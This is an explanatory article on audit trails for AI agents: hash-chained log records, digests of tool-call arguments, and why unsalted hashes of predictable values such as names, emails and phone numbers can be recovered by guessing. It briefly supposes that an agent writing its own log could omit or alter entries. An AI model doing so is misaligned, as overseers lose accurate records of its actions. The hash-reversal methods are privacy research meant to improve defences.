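# Auditing AI agent actions without keeping sensitive content, and the limits of hashing

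## What an AI agent's audit record contains and why its contents are hashed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by sending requests to other software. It might pay an invoice, search a customer database or book a flight. Organizations that run agents keep an audit trail, an ordered record of the agent's actions, so that other people can later check what happened. The recorded requests often contain account numbers, names and amounts, and sometimes passwords. Some recent proposals for agent logs therefore replace these values with a hash, a short fixed-length code computed from them. Anyone who later obtains the original values can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the log. Being able to check the values this way doesn't guarantee that the hash keeps them secret from someone who has only the log.

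### Agents, tool calls and arguments

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents, which it defines as autonomous software that uses one or more large language models to make decisions and act "with limited or no human intervention per action". It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts carry no endorsement and expire after six months. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026, and a revision followed in August.

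A language model by itself only produces text, so another program has to carry out its actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives a list of tools, meaning outside programs it may use, and writes a structured request. A host program executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may use it to choose the next step. The paper's definition covers any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, including reading a mailbox or moving money.

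Each such request is a tool call, which consists of a tool name and arguments. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open specification for connecting language models to other software, the tool is `get_weather` and its one argument, `location`, has the value "New York". The tool's schema, a machine-readable list of its arguments and their types, requires `location` to be text containing a city name or zip code. The arguments are "structured" in that the model fills in named slots instead of writing a free-form sentence. Anyone who can read the schema therefore knows which slots a call may have had and what sort of value belongs in each.

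Tool arguments can be more sensitive than the name of a city. Surapani and colleagues also work through a travel booking, in which a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. At the end of the task, a payment tool receives the amount of 847 US dollars, the user's stored card and the merchant's name. The Model Context Protocol pages include a database tool whose argument is the full text of a query, and a query about a customer may well contain the customer's name.

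The Model Context Protocol specification is written on the assumption that arguments will sometimes contain secrets. It lets developers copy chosen arguments into the headers of a web request, where network equipment can read them, but warns against doing this with passwords, API keys (secret codes that give one program access to another), tokens or personally identifiable information. It also advises developers to log tool use for audit. A developer who follows that advice by logging every call in full will collect the same passwords and personal details in the log.

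Leaving the calls out of the log is not a good solution either. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who approved them. In one hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers then need to know which version of the model was running, what its settings were and who approved it. In many organizations, that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. The paper covers the whole life of a model, from training to deployment.

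In another Internet-Draft, *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, Sahu (2026) focuses more narrowly on single actions, asking what the agent did, under whose authority, and whether someone who distrusts the operator can check the answer. According to Sahu, ordinary application logs don't allow that check because the operator whose conduct is in question writes them and can edit them.

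Sahu's format has a field called `params` for details of the action, which he considers the field most likely to hold sensitive content. Operators keep audit records for long periods, export them to auditors and let outsiders verify them, so anything in `params` is shared more widely and kept longer than the contents of an ordinary log. (Sharif recommends keeping records for at least twelve months where the EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk, and six months otherwise.) Sahu advises recording identifiers, counts, decisions and digests, and leaving out message bodies, file contents, credentials and personal data. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a 2026 proposal for anchoring agent records to a blockchain, lists tool-call parameters among the evidence an agent produces and similarly recommends keeping the sensitive material off the chain.

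### One payment in six records

Sharif's draft ends with a complete sample log, in which a payment agent at a fictional company transfers 500 British pounds. The session lasts 1.21 seconds and produces six records. Each record is an object in JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values.

Record 1 opens the session and lists the agent's three tools, which handle transfers, sanctions screening and balance queries. In record 2 the agent calls the screening tool, and record 3 holds the reply, "clear", with the date of the sanctions list. Record 4 is a decision to approve the payment. It cites a numbered payment policy and gives a confidence of 0.97 and a risk score of 0.12. Record 5 is the payment, and record 6 closes the session.

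These are the main fields of record 5:

| Field | Content in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | the payment bot, version 2.1.0 | which agent acted, and which release of its software |
| `timestamp` | 29 March 2026, 14:00:00.320 UTC | when the event occurred |
| `action_type` | `tool_call` | the kind of event, from a list of seven |
| `tool_name` | `payment_transfer` | the tool that the agent called |
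| `parameters_hash` | `d4735e3a265e16ee...` | a digest of the arguments |
| `outcome` | `success` | the result, from a list of five |
| `parent_record_id` | the identifier of record 4 | which record came immediately before |
| `prev_hash` | `e7f6c011776e8db7c...` | a digest of the whole of record 4 |

The digests are shortened sample values. A real one has 64 characters.

The identity fields identify the software, not the customer. Another field gives the component that wrote the record, here a gateway between the agent and the outside services. Sharif prefers this to letting an agent write its own log, because the agent could omit or alter entries. The `outcome` field would read `denied` if a policy check had blocked the payment, or `escalated` if the agent had passed it to a human. Record 5 also lists record 4 as its authorization, so a reader can connect the transfer to the decision behind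 it.

A reader cannot find the payee in the records. Sharif does not print the transfer's arguments, which presumably include at least a destination account, an amount and a currency. The `parameters_hash` field holds a digest in their place. The screening call in record 2 also has a digest in place of the name the agent screened. However, the amount and currency appear in plain text, as 500.00 and GBP, in record 4's optional cost field.

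The log shows which version of the agent made the transfer, when, and under which policy. It also shows that the sanctions check was clear beforehand and that the transfer succeeded. An investigator has to use another system to learn who received the money. Sharif allows operators to keep the raw data if they need it, but they must store it separately, under access controls, and link it to the log by record number.

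### How the digests work

Sharif's format uses the hash function SHA-256, which comes from the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), a US federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SHA-256 takes a string of bytes of practically any length and returns a 32-byte digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f). The same bytes always give the same digest on any machine, and computing it requires no secret.

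NIST calls the function secure because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing to find a message that matches a given digest, or to find two different messages with the same digest. Any change to a message, even to a single digit of an account number, will with very high probability change its digest.

That sensitivity creates a practical difficulty, because the same data can take many forms as text. Take these two lines:

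`{"amount": 500.00, "currency": "GBP"}`

`{"currency":"GBP","amount":500}`

A payment system would process the two lines identically, but they are different strings of bytes, so their SHA-256 digests are unrelated. An investigator who hashed the second line and compared the result with a digest of the first would wrongly conclude that someone had altered the payment.

Canonicalization is the remedy. It is a set of rules that turn equivalent data into one exact string of bytes before hashing. Sharif requires the rules of RFC 8785, which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published for information and not as an internet standard. The rules are short:

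1. Remove the white space between elements.
2. Write each number in one fixed style, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5.
3. Sort the named fields, including those inside nested objects, but leave the order of lists alone.
4. Encode the result as UTF-8, a standard way of turning text into bytes.

Both lines above then become `{"amount":500,"currency":"GBP"}`, and the digests agree.

Some differences survive the procedure from Rundgren and colleagues. It leaves text unchanged, so an accented name that two systems encode differently still produces two different digests. It also treats numbers as double-precision values, the ordinary computer format for decimals, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. Some 16-digit card numbers are larger than that, and Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long integers as text.

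With a digest and a canonical form in hand, a logging program can build a hash chain, in which each record contains the digest of the record before it. Sharif gives the rule as a formula:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

To link a new record to the previous one, the logging system puts the complete previous record in canonical form using JCS (RFC 8785) and hashes it. It then stores the digest in hexadecimal as the new record's `prev_hash`. The first record has no predecessor, so its `prev_hash` is empty.

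Suppose someone later changes the amount in record 4 from 500.00 to 50.00. The digest of record 4 no longer matches the `prev_hash` in record 5. The editor can correct that `prev_hash`, but this changes the digest of record 5, so the `prev_hash` in record 6 is now wrong. Hiding one edit therefore requires rewriting every later record.

An operator who controls the entire log can rewrite all of it undetected, so designers add a safeguard outside the operator's reach. Sharif's closing record contains one digest covering all the links in the session, and he recommends storing it in a separate system that only accepts additions. He also permits digital signatures on each record, while Sahu requires them. In *aiAuthZ*, a proposed authorization system for agents with a similar chain of numbered rows, the operator can export the latest digest for the same purpose. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that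 without an outside copy, nobody could detect that a privileged user had rewritten the whole table.

Designs differ on what to hash. Sahu hashes each line of the log exactly as the signer wrote it, so a verifier can check the links without canonicalizing the log. He also cautions developers to call such a chain tamper-evident, never tamper-proof. An edit leaves traces, but nothing physically prevents it, and an action that nobody recorded leaves no trace.

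### Integrity and secrecy

Record 5 needs `parameters_hash` as well as `prev_hash` because the log doesn't contain the arguments themselves. The chain covers every field in every record, so if the log held the arguments in plain text, the chain would protect them against later changes just as well as it protects the timestamp. Since the arguments are left out, the record includes a separate digest of them, which has to serve two purposes.

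It has to preserve integrity, so that an investigator can tell whether the arguments have changed. Months after the transfer, the company retrieves the original arguments from its payment system. The investigator puts them in the agreed form, hashes them and compares the result with `parameters_hash`. A match shows that these were the arguments when the gateway wrote the record, because finding a different set with the same digest is infeasible. A mismatch is harder to read. Someone may have changed the data, or the two sides may have serialized it differently, meaning that they turned it into bytes in different ways. (Sharif's definition of the field speaks only of "serialized parameters", without naming a method, although RFC 8785 is compulsory for the links of the chain.)

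The digest also has to preserve secrecy. Sharif uses digests to keep raw personal data out of the log as a form of data minimization, the principle of holding only the personal data that a purpose requires. An auditor who wants to confirm that a payment followed policy may not need the payee's account number, and under this principle should not receive it. The digest achieves this only if the auditor cannot recover the number from it. Cryptographers treat the two requirements separately, calling the first binding and the second hiding.

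How well a digest hides its input depends partly on what else is hashed with it. A bare digest is computed from a value alone. Sharif defines `parameters_hash` as a digest of only the parameters, so it is a bare digest. The sample records also contain a random number called a nonce, but it is used to detect replayed records and is not included in `parameters_hash`.

A salt is a string of random bytes that a program hashes together with a value so that equal values give different digests. NIST's glossary describes a salt as a non-secret value, usually used to stop an attacker from reusing the results of one computation elsewhere. A keyed digest is one that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The best-known construction is HMAC, which combines a key with an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256.

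Engineers understand the integrity side well, but since the end of 2026 there is reason for a small reservation about cryptography in general. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, and nothing in their statement connects the weaknesses with SHA-256.

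A digest can fail to keep a value secret even without any such weakness. NIST's assurance is about how hard it is to find a message from its digest, and it is most convincing when the message could be almost anything. Tool arguments are often much more predictable. A currency code comes from a short published list, a payment is often a round sum, and the payee may be one of a few hundred suppliers. Anyone who holds the log can hash a guess and check whether it matches the digest, as the investigator does.

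## When a hash hides its input and when it does not

Someone can recover a payee's account number from its digest by guessing, because the usual secrecy guarantee for hash functions, called preimage resistance, does not cover predictable inputs. A hash function is preimage resistant if nobody can feasibly find a preimage of a digest, meaning any input that hashes to it. This definition leaves out how the input was chosen, which matters a great deal for tool arguments.

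### Preimage resistance

Rogaway and Shrimpton, in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, set out seven formal definitions of hash security because they found the informal ones ambiguous. One of them suits a single public function such as SHA-256. It takes the form of a game:

1. A referee picks a message M at random from all strings of m bits, each equally likely.
2. The referee computes the digest Y = H(M) and gives Y to an adversary.
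3. The adversary wins by producing any message that hashes to Y.

The function is preimage resistant if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. This guarantee is for a random string of m bits, and currency codes and surnames are not chosen that way. Rogaway and Shrimpton could not simply drop the random choice, because if the function and the digest were both fixed in advance, an adversary could win with a program that already contained the answer.

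Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2018) advised the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which had said publicly that it would irreversibly hash the names from the 2016 census. They replied in *Options for encoding names for data linking* that a hash can be irreversible only if the input comes "randomly and uniformly" from a set too large to search. In their view, research on matching personal records has persistently misunderstood this.

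The integrity guarantee also holds for short, predictable messages. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest, even when they are free to choose both. An investigator can therefore use the digest of "GBP" to detect a change of currency, although anyone could guess the input.

For short inputs, collision resistance does not guarantee preimage resistance. Rogaway and Shrimpton proved that the first implies the second only to the extent that the function compresses its input. An account number is much shorter than a 256-bit digest, so the function does not compress it and the implication does not hold. As an extreme case, a function that returned short inputs unchanged would have no collisions among them but would not hide any of them.

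### Counting the guesses

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Erlich and Narayanan (2013), in *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy*, explain that one fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and two independent tosses have two. A choice among N equally likely values has log2(N) bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

Suppose that someone tries N equally likely values one at a time. The right value is as likely to come first as second or last, so the expected number of guesses is

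(1 + 2 + ... + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

Culnane and colleagues count fewer than 400,000 surnames in use in Australia, so a surname carries less than 19 bits of information. If all surnames were equally common, finding one from its digest would take about 200,000 guesses on average. At a seminar for the bureau, they recovered a volunteer's name from its SHA-256 digest in a few seconds. They write that the modern standard is at least 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and an average search would take half that many guesses. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long in both cases, but its length does not make an input from a small set harder to guess.

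Surnames are not equally common, of course, and a sensible guesser starts with the common ones. Bonneau, Just and Matthews, in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much this helps. They were studying security questions of the "mother's maiden name" kind, and they collected name frequencies from many countries. If the values have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, from most to least common, the three main measures are:

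- Shannon entropy, the usual meaning of "entropy": −Σ pi log2(pi)
- Min-entropy, which depends only on the most common value: −log2(p1)
- Guessing entropy, the expected number of guesses in the best order: Σ i × pi

When all N values are equally likely, Shannon entropy and min-entropy are equal, and guessing entropy is (N + 1) / 2. Otherwise, Shannon entropy and min-entropy can differ widely. If a company sends half its payments to one supplier and spreads the rest evenly over 1,024 others, the Shannon entropy of the payee is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely suppliers. The min-entropy is 1 bit, because guessing the main supplier is right half the time.

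Bonneau and colleagues consider Shannon entropy a poor guide to guessing. It corresponds to the number of yes-or-no questions needed when each question may be about a whole group of values, such as "is the name in the first half of the list?" With a digest, a guesser can test only one value at a time. Their figures for Australian surnames, with the bits converted back by their formulas, are as follows:

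| Measure | Bits | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of surnames, ignoring frequency | 18.6 | 400,000 names |
| Guessing entropy | 15.3 | 20,000 guesses on average |
| Shannon entropy | 14.1 | 14 questions about groups of names |
| Guesswork for a 50% chance of success | 11.8 | the 1,800 commonest names |
| Min-entropy | 6.8 | one person in 110, named Smith |

Knowing the frequencies cuts the average search by a factor of ten. The relevant row depends on the guesser's goal. Someone after one particular record may have to work through the rare names. A guesser who has thousands of records and wants to open only a few can try "Smith" on all of them, and min-entropy is the better measure of that risk. Bonneau and colleagues also distinguish guessing at a login page, where the site can block an account after a few wrong answers, from searching offline against a digest, where nobody can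 stop the guesser. Anyone with a copy of the log can search offline.

Context can shrink the set of candidates further. In the AEPD's *Introducción al hash como técnica de seudonimización de datos personales* (2019), Spain's data protection authority works through the example of a mobile phone number. Stored as 12 characters, the number takes up 96 bits. The plus sign and the Spanish prefix are known, which leaves nine digits and a billion combinations. Spanish mobile numbers begin with 6 or 7, which leaves 200 million. The largest operator has fewer than 20 million lines, so someone who knows the operator and has a list of its numbers faces about 24 bits of uncertainty. (The paper gives 20 bits, but that would be only a million numbers.)

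An agent's log contains plenty of context that can help someone guess a hashed input. Sharif's sample log shows the amount and currency in plain text, so if the hashed arguments are an account, an amount and a currency, only the account remains to be guessed. Adding up the entropy of the separate fields would therefore overstate the protection. Erlich and Narayanan make the same point about personal data, where learning a person's state adds nothing once someone knows their zip code.

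Hashing several unknown arguments together makes them harder to guess. With 300 possible payees and 2,000 possible amounts, someone would have to try up to 600,000 inputs against one digest of the pair, but only 2,300 against two separate digests. Including an argument such as a long random reference number helps much more, provided it appears nowhere else in the log, because nobody could then test a guess at the payee without also guessing the reference number.

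### Why a sound hash function does not prevent guessing

Enumeration means hashing likely candidates until one matches. It only runs the hash function forwards, as designed, so it does not depend on weaknesses like those that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. An ideal function that assigned an unrelated random digest to every input would be just as exposed, because the guesser only needs to compute each candidate's digest.

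Culnane and colleagues show that the difficulty also applies to other encodings. Suppose the bureau wants to match names in a new file against encoded names in an old one. It needs a procedure that takes a plain name and an encoded name and reports whether they match. Anyone able to run that procedure can run it on every name in the directory, whether the encoding is a hash, a keyed digest, encryption or a random number with a lookup table.

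The same reasoning applies to an audit trail. If an operator lets everybody verify a predictable value, everybody can also find it by guessing. The operator can limit this by making the computation depend on a secret and controlling who gets the secret, or by discarding information. Culnane and colleagues describe a lossy encoding that gives several names the same code, so that a guesser cannot tell which is right. An investigator can't tell either, so a payment record that fits fifty payees equally well would settle few disputes.

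Canonicalization makes the investigator's check reliable, but it also makes guessing slightly easier. Without an agreed format, a guesser with the right account number might still miss the match, because three named arguments can appear in six orders, and different number styles and spacing multiply the versions to try. RFC 8785 leaves only one version, and its rules are public.

Giving up canonicalization would do little to protect the input. Software tends to write JSON in a few common ways, and a guesser could try each of them. A format obscure enough to stop the guesser would also stop an investigator who did not know it. *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026), an Internet-Draft on deriving repeatable identifiers from structured records, states, "Bare digests of low-entropy fields are not confidential."

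### Commitments

A commitment scheme gets around the problem by adding a second unknown. To commit to a message m, a person picks a random value r, computes a commitment c from the two, and publishes c. To open the commitment later, the person reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute c. The scheme needs two properties:

- **Hiding:** before the opening, c tells an observer nothing useful about m, even if the observer knows that m is one of only two possible messages.
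- **Binding:** the person who published c cannot open it to a different message.

A bare digest is binding, but it cannot be hiding in this sense. An observer who knows that the message is either "approve" or "deny" can hash both words and compare the results with the digest. The same attack works against any fixed public calculation on the message alone, however complex.

The simplest remedy is a salted hash, c = H(r, m), where r is a fresh random salt of, for example, 128 bits. An observer who suspects one of two payees must then also find the salt, which has 2^128 possible values. Binding follows from collision resistance, because two different openings of the same commitment would be a collision. Hiding requires a slightly stronger assumption than preimage resistance, since a function could be hard to invert and still leak part of its input. Cryptographers often analyze the scheme as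 if the hash function were completely random.

Both properties of this salted hash depend on limits to computing power. Without those limits, the committer could search for a collision and an observer could try every salt. The AEPD describes a design with a longer salt, containing so much single-use randomness that, for any message, some choice of random values would probably produce the same digest. An exhaustive search would then not identify the true message, and finding a false message that matches the digest would still be very difficult with present technology.

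Pedersen commitments make the hiding property exact. They use a group, a set of elements with a multiplication rule, whose number of elements is a large prime q. Two public elements g and h are chosen so that nobody knows the exponent x for which g^x = h. The commitment is

c = g^m × h^r

with r picked at random from 0 to q − 1. For every possible message there is exactly one r that gives the same c, so the commitment carries no information about the message. Hiding is unconditional, and no amount of computing power helps the observer.

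Binding holds only if the discrete logarithm problem is infeasible. Someone who could open c both as (m, r) and as (m′, r′) could solve that problem by calculating the secret exponent as x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r), modulo q. No scheme of this kind can make both hiding and binding unconditional. If c fits every message equally well, other openings exist, and only a lack of computing power keeps the committer from finding them.

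### Where the salt is kept

A salted digest hides a predictable value only from people who don't have the salt. The main arrangements compare as follows, assuming long random salts:

| Input to the hash | Can a reader of the log test guesses? | Do equal values give equal digests? |
|---|---|---|
| The value alone | Yes, against all records at once | Yes |
| The value and a fresh salt, with the salt in the log | Yes, one record at a time | No |
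| The value and a fresh salt, with the salt elsewhere | No | No |
| The value and one shared salt, with the salt in the log | Yes, against all records at once | Yes |
| The value and one shared salt, with the salt elsewhere | No, unless the salt leaks | Yes |

Hashing each input with a fresh salt, stored beside the digest, stops a guesser from reusing work. Without salts, someone can hash 400,000 surnames once and compare the results with every record. Salts force them to hash the list again for each record, so searching 10,000 records takes up to 10,000 times as much computation. But any single record is as easy to search as before, because the guesser can read the salt and include it in each guess, so a salt in the log gives almost no protection if the operator is worried about one customer's records.

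If the salts are stored separately from the log, each hash hides its input as a commitment does. Someone with only the log cannot test a guess, but an investigator who receives the value and its salt can check the record. The operator then has to protect and preserve a second store. Anyone who copies the salts can test guesses against the log, and if the operator loses a salt, nobody can verify that record. In the AEPD's single-use design, the organization also keeps each salt confidential, or deletes it along with the message when it wants to prevent anyone from connecting the hash to the message.

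A shared salt is easier to manage, but it has to stay secret, so it works more like a key than the non-secret salt in NIST's glossary. The AEPD warns that secrecy is harder to maintain when many systems need the same salt, and that short salts can be guessed. Someone who knows the details of one payment could try possible salts until one produced the recorded hash, then use that salt to test guesses about the other records.

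If the operator gives an auditor the shared salt to check one record, the auditor can also use it to test guesses against every other record. For low-entropy fields, Mih and Sokolov recommend either a separate salt for each issuer (a party that signs records) or a selective-disclosure mechanism, which reveals chosen fields separately. A per-issuer salt has the same limitation, because it covers all of that issuer's records.

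### Linking records without recovering the value

Equal inputs give equal bare digests, so a reader can tell that two records contain the same value without knowing or guessing what it is. Mih and Sokolov list this linkability as a separate privacy risk, since stable digests let people correlate records and may reveal relationships or the state of a workflow.

Which log entries a reader can link depends on what goes into the hash. In Sharif's sample log, one digest covers all the arguments of a call. If the sanctions-screening tool takes only a name, every screening of the same person produces the same digest, in every session. The payment tool's arguments presumably include the amount, so its digest repeats only when all the arguments do, as with a fixed monthly rent. Two companies that use the same tool, the same canonical form and plain SHA-256 could also compare logs and find the customers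 they have in common.

Hashing with a secret key still lets a reader link records that contain the same value. Culnane and colleagues point out that HMAC always gives the same result for the same message and key, whereas encryption schemes generally add randomness so that repeated messages look different. Repetition can also reveal the value itself. In a large file of Australian surnames hashed under one key, the most frequent digest is probably Smith's, and a reader can infer this without learning the key or hashing anything. If a single record is identified in some other way, perhaps because a customer remembers when a payment arrived, every record with the same digest is identified too.

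A fresh salt for each record breaks these links, including for auditors, who can no longer find an invoice that an agent paid twice by searching the log for a repeated digest.

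## Tests that recovered hashed passwords, names and device addresses

Researchers have tried to recover hashed passwords, email addresses, phone numbers and the hardware addresses of phones and laptops by guessing. In the tests on identifiers, the share they recovered depended mostly on how complete their list of guesses was. A slower hash function made the search take longer but did not prevent it.

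### Passwords

If a computer checked logins against a file of stored passwords, anyone who copied the file could log in as any user. *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies* (Reardon, Egelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that encrypting the file would not help much, because the computer needs the key in memory to check each login, and an intruder who can read the file may be able to read the key too. Systems therefore store a digest of each password, hash whatever the user types at login, and compare the two.

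Many people choose predictable passwords, so a thief who has the file of hashed passwords can guess them. Salting gives each user a different salt, usually stored beside the digest, so the thief has to search for each password separately. Reardon and colleagues trace this defense to a 1979 paper by Robert Morris and Ken Thompson.

Designers also make each guess take more computation. A password system can repeat an ordinary hash thousands or millions of times, adding a delay that a user barely notices when logging in but that a guesser faces for every candidate. Graphics cards weaken this defence because they compute many guesses at once, which helps a guesser but not a server checking a single login. Memory-hard functions reduce that advantage by requiring a large amount of memory for each computation, which makes it harder to run thousands at once. The best known is Argon2, which won an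 open competition in 2015 and which Reardon and colleagues still considered best practice ten years later.

Demir, Cunche and Lauradoux (2014), in *Analysing the privacy policies of Wi-Fi trackers*, tested bcrypt, an older slow function that is not memory-hard. Guessing took about 21,000 times as long with bcrypt as with SHA-512, a relative of SHA-256 with longer output. They still considered bcrypt only a temporary solution because computers keep getting faster.

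Slow hashing makes each guess take longer but doesn't increase the number of likely inputs, so it can't hide which of two words was hashed. If the list of likely inputs is long and varied, the extra time may be enough to deter someone from guessing. The logging system also has to compute the slow hash once per tool call, which limits how slow an operator can make the function.

NIST's 2017 password guidelines, as Reardon and colleagues summarize them, combine slow, salted hashes with limits on login attempts and a change of password after a suspected leak. The password change is important because designers assume that someone will eventually reverse a leaked hash. Salting and slow hashing give users time to make that change. People whose details appear in an audit trail don't have that option. A customer can't reasonably change her name after a leak, and the operator may have to keep the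 log for a year or more.

### Email addresses

Reardon and colleagues also ran one of the larger tests on identifiers. They approached data brokers, companies that sell personal data, and four of them supplied free samples totaling 6,040,775 rows. Each row paired a hashed email address with the advertising identifier of a mobile device. The brokers described such data as anonymous, but they had hashed the addresses without salts or a slow hash function.

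The team tried several sources of candidates:

| Source of candidates | Digests tested | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 billion addresses from six public data breaches | 6.04 million | 42% |
| 5.7 billion addresses held by the website Have I Been Pwned | 1.1 million | 88% |
| Guesses generated by password researchers | more than 6 million | over 97% |
| Artificial addresses built from names, words and numbers | the brokers' samples | more than half |

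Collecting the breach data for the first test took an hour or two. The team estimated that the list held 30 to 40% of all existing email addresses, so a 42% recovery rate is about what one would expect. The rates for the four brokers ranged from 41 to 54%.

Have I Been Pwned tells people whether their email address has appeared in a data breach. Its founder, Troy Hunt, could check only three of the samples, because the largest used MD5, an old hash function whose digests the site does not store. The password researchers did not have this restriction, and their guessing took days.

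The artificial addresses are perhaps the most relevant to tool arguments, because the team did not need to have seen them before. People tend to build email addresses from a first name, a surname, an initial or a couple of digits, followed by one of a few popular domains. The most productive pattern, a single name, word or number before the "@", matched 23.5% of the digests.

The team worked only with brokers that handed over data without a contract, so the results may not represent the whole industry. That limitation matters less for whether hashing hides an email address.

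### Names and device addresses

Culnane and colleagues showed at the Australian Bureau of Statistics that they could recover a hashed name. They tested only one name, so there is no recovery rate, but the same method would have worked on any other name in the directory they searched.

Researchers have measured how well hashing protects MAC addresses, the 48-bit numbers that identify Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. A phone looking for a network broadcasts its address, and shops and road operators have recorded these broadcasts to track people's movements. Demir and colleagues read the privacy policies of 15 companies that sold such tracking systems and found that several relied on hashing to anonymize the addresses.

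MAC addresses are easier to guess than their 2^48 possible values, or about 281 trillion, suggest. Demir and colleagues calculated that hashing all of them with SHA-1, an older hash function, would take 296 days on a laptop and 2.6 days on a graphics card.

However, most of those values don't belong to any device. The first 24 bits are a prefix that identifies the manufacturer, and only about 0.1% of the possible prefixes had been allocated. The researchers collected more than 15,000 addresses in public places and found 859 prefixes among them. A few manufacturers dominated, and 87 prefixes covered half the sample.

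They used these frequencies to search for 1,000 hashed addresses, with the commonest prefixes first:

| Prefixes searched | Share recovered | MD5 | SHA-1 | SHA-512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 50% | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 361 | 90% | 5 seconds | 6 seconds | 91 seconds |
| 709 | 99% | 7 seconds | 11 seconds | 160 seconds |

These results probably overstate the method's performance slightly, because the prefix frequencies came from the researchers' own sample and the mix of devices would be different in another city or year. But some tracking companies stored the manufacturer's name beside the digest, which would have shortened the search further.

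Marx, Zimmer and colleagues (2018), in *Hashing of personally identifiable information is not sufficient*, did not rely on a sample. Ali and Dyo (2020), in *Practical Hash-Based Anonymity for MAC Addresses*, report that the search covered all 4.1 × 10^11 addresses with an allocated prefix. It recovered all of one million hashed addresses in about four minutes with MD5 and a little over 13 minutes with SHA-256. Addresses from rare brands were no safer than those from common ones.

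### Phone numbers

Messaging apps often check which of a user's contacts already have an account, and several have done this by sending hashed phone numbers to the company's server. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues tested whether the company, or anyone who broke into its server, could recover the numbers from the hashes.

National numbering plans allow about 52 trillion phone numbers worldwide, of which 758 billion are mobile numbers. Removing the mobile numbers that validation software or WhatsApp rejected left 118 billion to guess.

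A consumer graphics card searched all 118 billion numbers for matches with a million digests in about 65 seconds for SHA-1 and 302 seconds for SHA-256. A compressed table of precomputed results took about a day to build and filled 30.4 gigabytes. It recovered more than 99.99% of numbers at roughly 40 milliseconds each. Fresh salts would make such a table useless.

Search time grew much more slowly than the number of digests. Searching for 10,000 SHA-256 digests took 134 seconds, only a little more than twice as long as searching for 100. A large log without salts therefore takes much less time per record to search than a small one.

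Such timings go out of date quickly, and not only because hardware improves. The same graphics card needed about 25 hours for the SHA-256 search with the least efficient software that Hagen and colleagues tried. In an earlier conference version of the paper, their best time for SHA-1 was more than 15 hours. An operator would be unwise to treat a published time as the minimum a guesser will need.

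The set of plausible phone numbers can also shrink as people learn which ranges are in use. For *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of candidate numbers to look up on WhatsApp, though they did not test hashes. Austria's rules allowed 511 billion mobile numbers, which the researchers reduced to 480 million by looking at which ranges people used. Their worldwide list had 63 billion numbers, of which 3.5 billion had a WhatsApp account.

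### Shortening the digest

If a full digest points to a single input, one remedy is to keep only part of the digest, so that several inputs share the same code. Kumar (2017), in *Security and Privacy of Hash-Based Software Applications*, gives the average number of inputs per code as n / 2^ℓ, where n is the number of possible identifiers and ℓ is the length of the shortened digest in bits. Marx and colleagues counted 4.1 × 10^11 possible MAC addresses, so about 24,000 addresses would share each code in a 24-bit digest.

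Kumar warns that this gives only weak anonymity. *The Pitfalls of Hashing for Privacy*, a 2017 tutorial that Kumar wrote with Demir, Cunche and Lauradoux, describes membership of such a group as the best privacy a hash function can offer, but finds several shortcomings in it.

Ali and Dyo describe a related 2016 proposal by Fuxjaeger and colleagues, who recognized that the allocated MAC addresses were easy to search and suggested dropping the manufacturer's prefix before storage. But manufacturers give consecutive blocks of addresses to particular models, so the remaining half can still reveal the kind of device.

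Ali and Dyo instead hash the whole address with Argon2 and a secret salt, then shorten the result. Hashing first scatters similar devices across the codes. They wanted to know how often the shortening would confuse two devices in the same data set. If there are m addresses and n possible codes, the chance that a given address shares its code with at least one other is

p = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(m−1)

The term in brackets is the chance that one other address gets a different code, and there are m − 1 others.

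To check the formula, they generated random addresses from a range of about 8.4 million, hashed them with a random salt and counted the collisions. They repeated this 100 times for each combination and took the median:

| Digest length | 1,000 addresses | 10,000 addresses | 100,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 bits | 11.1% | 62.6% | 95.9% |
| 17 bits | 0.7% | 7.1% | 48.7% |
| 20 bits | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.0% |

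The results fit the formula well where collisions are rare, and less well where they are common. (For 10,000 addresses and 13 bits, the formula gives about 70%.)

An operator has to choose the digest length before knowing how many records there will be, and may choose one that is too short. In Ali and Dyo's traffic example, 10,000 vehicles pass in 40 minutes, and about 1% of them share a 20-bit digest with another vehicle. Over a full day at the same rate there are 360,000 vehicles, and the figure rises to 29.1%.

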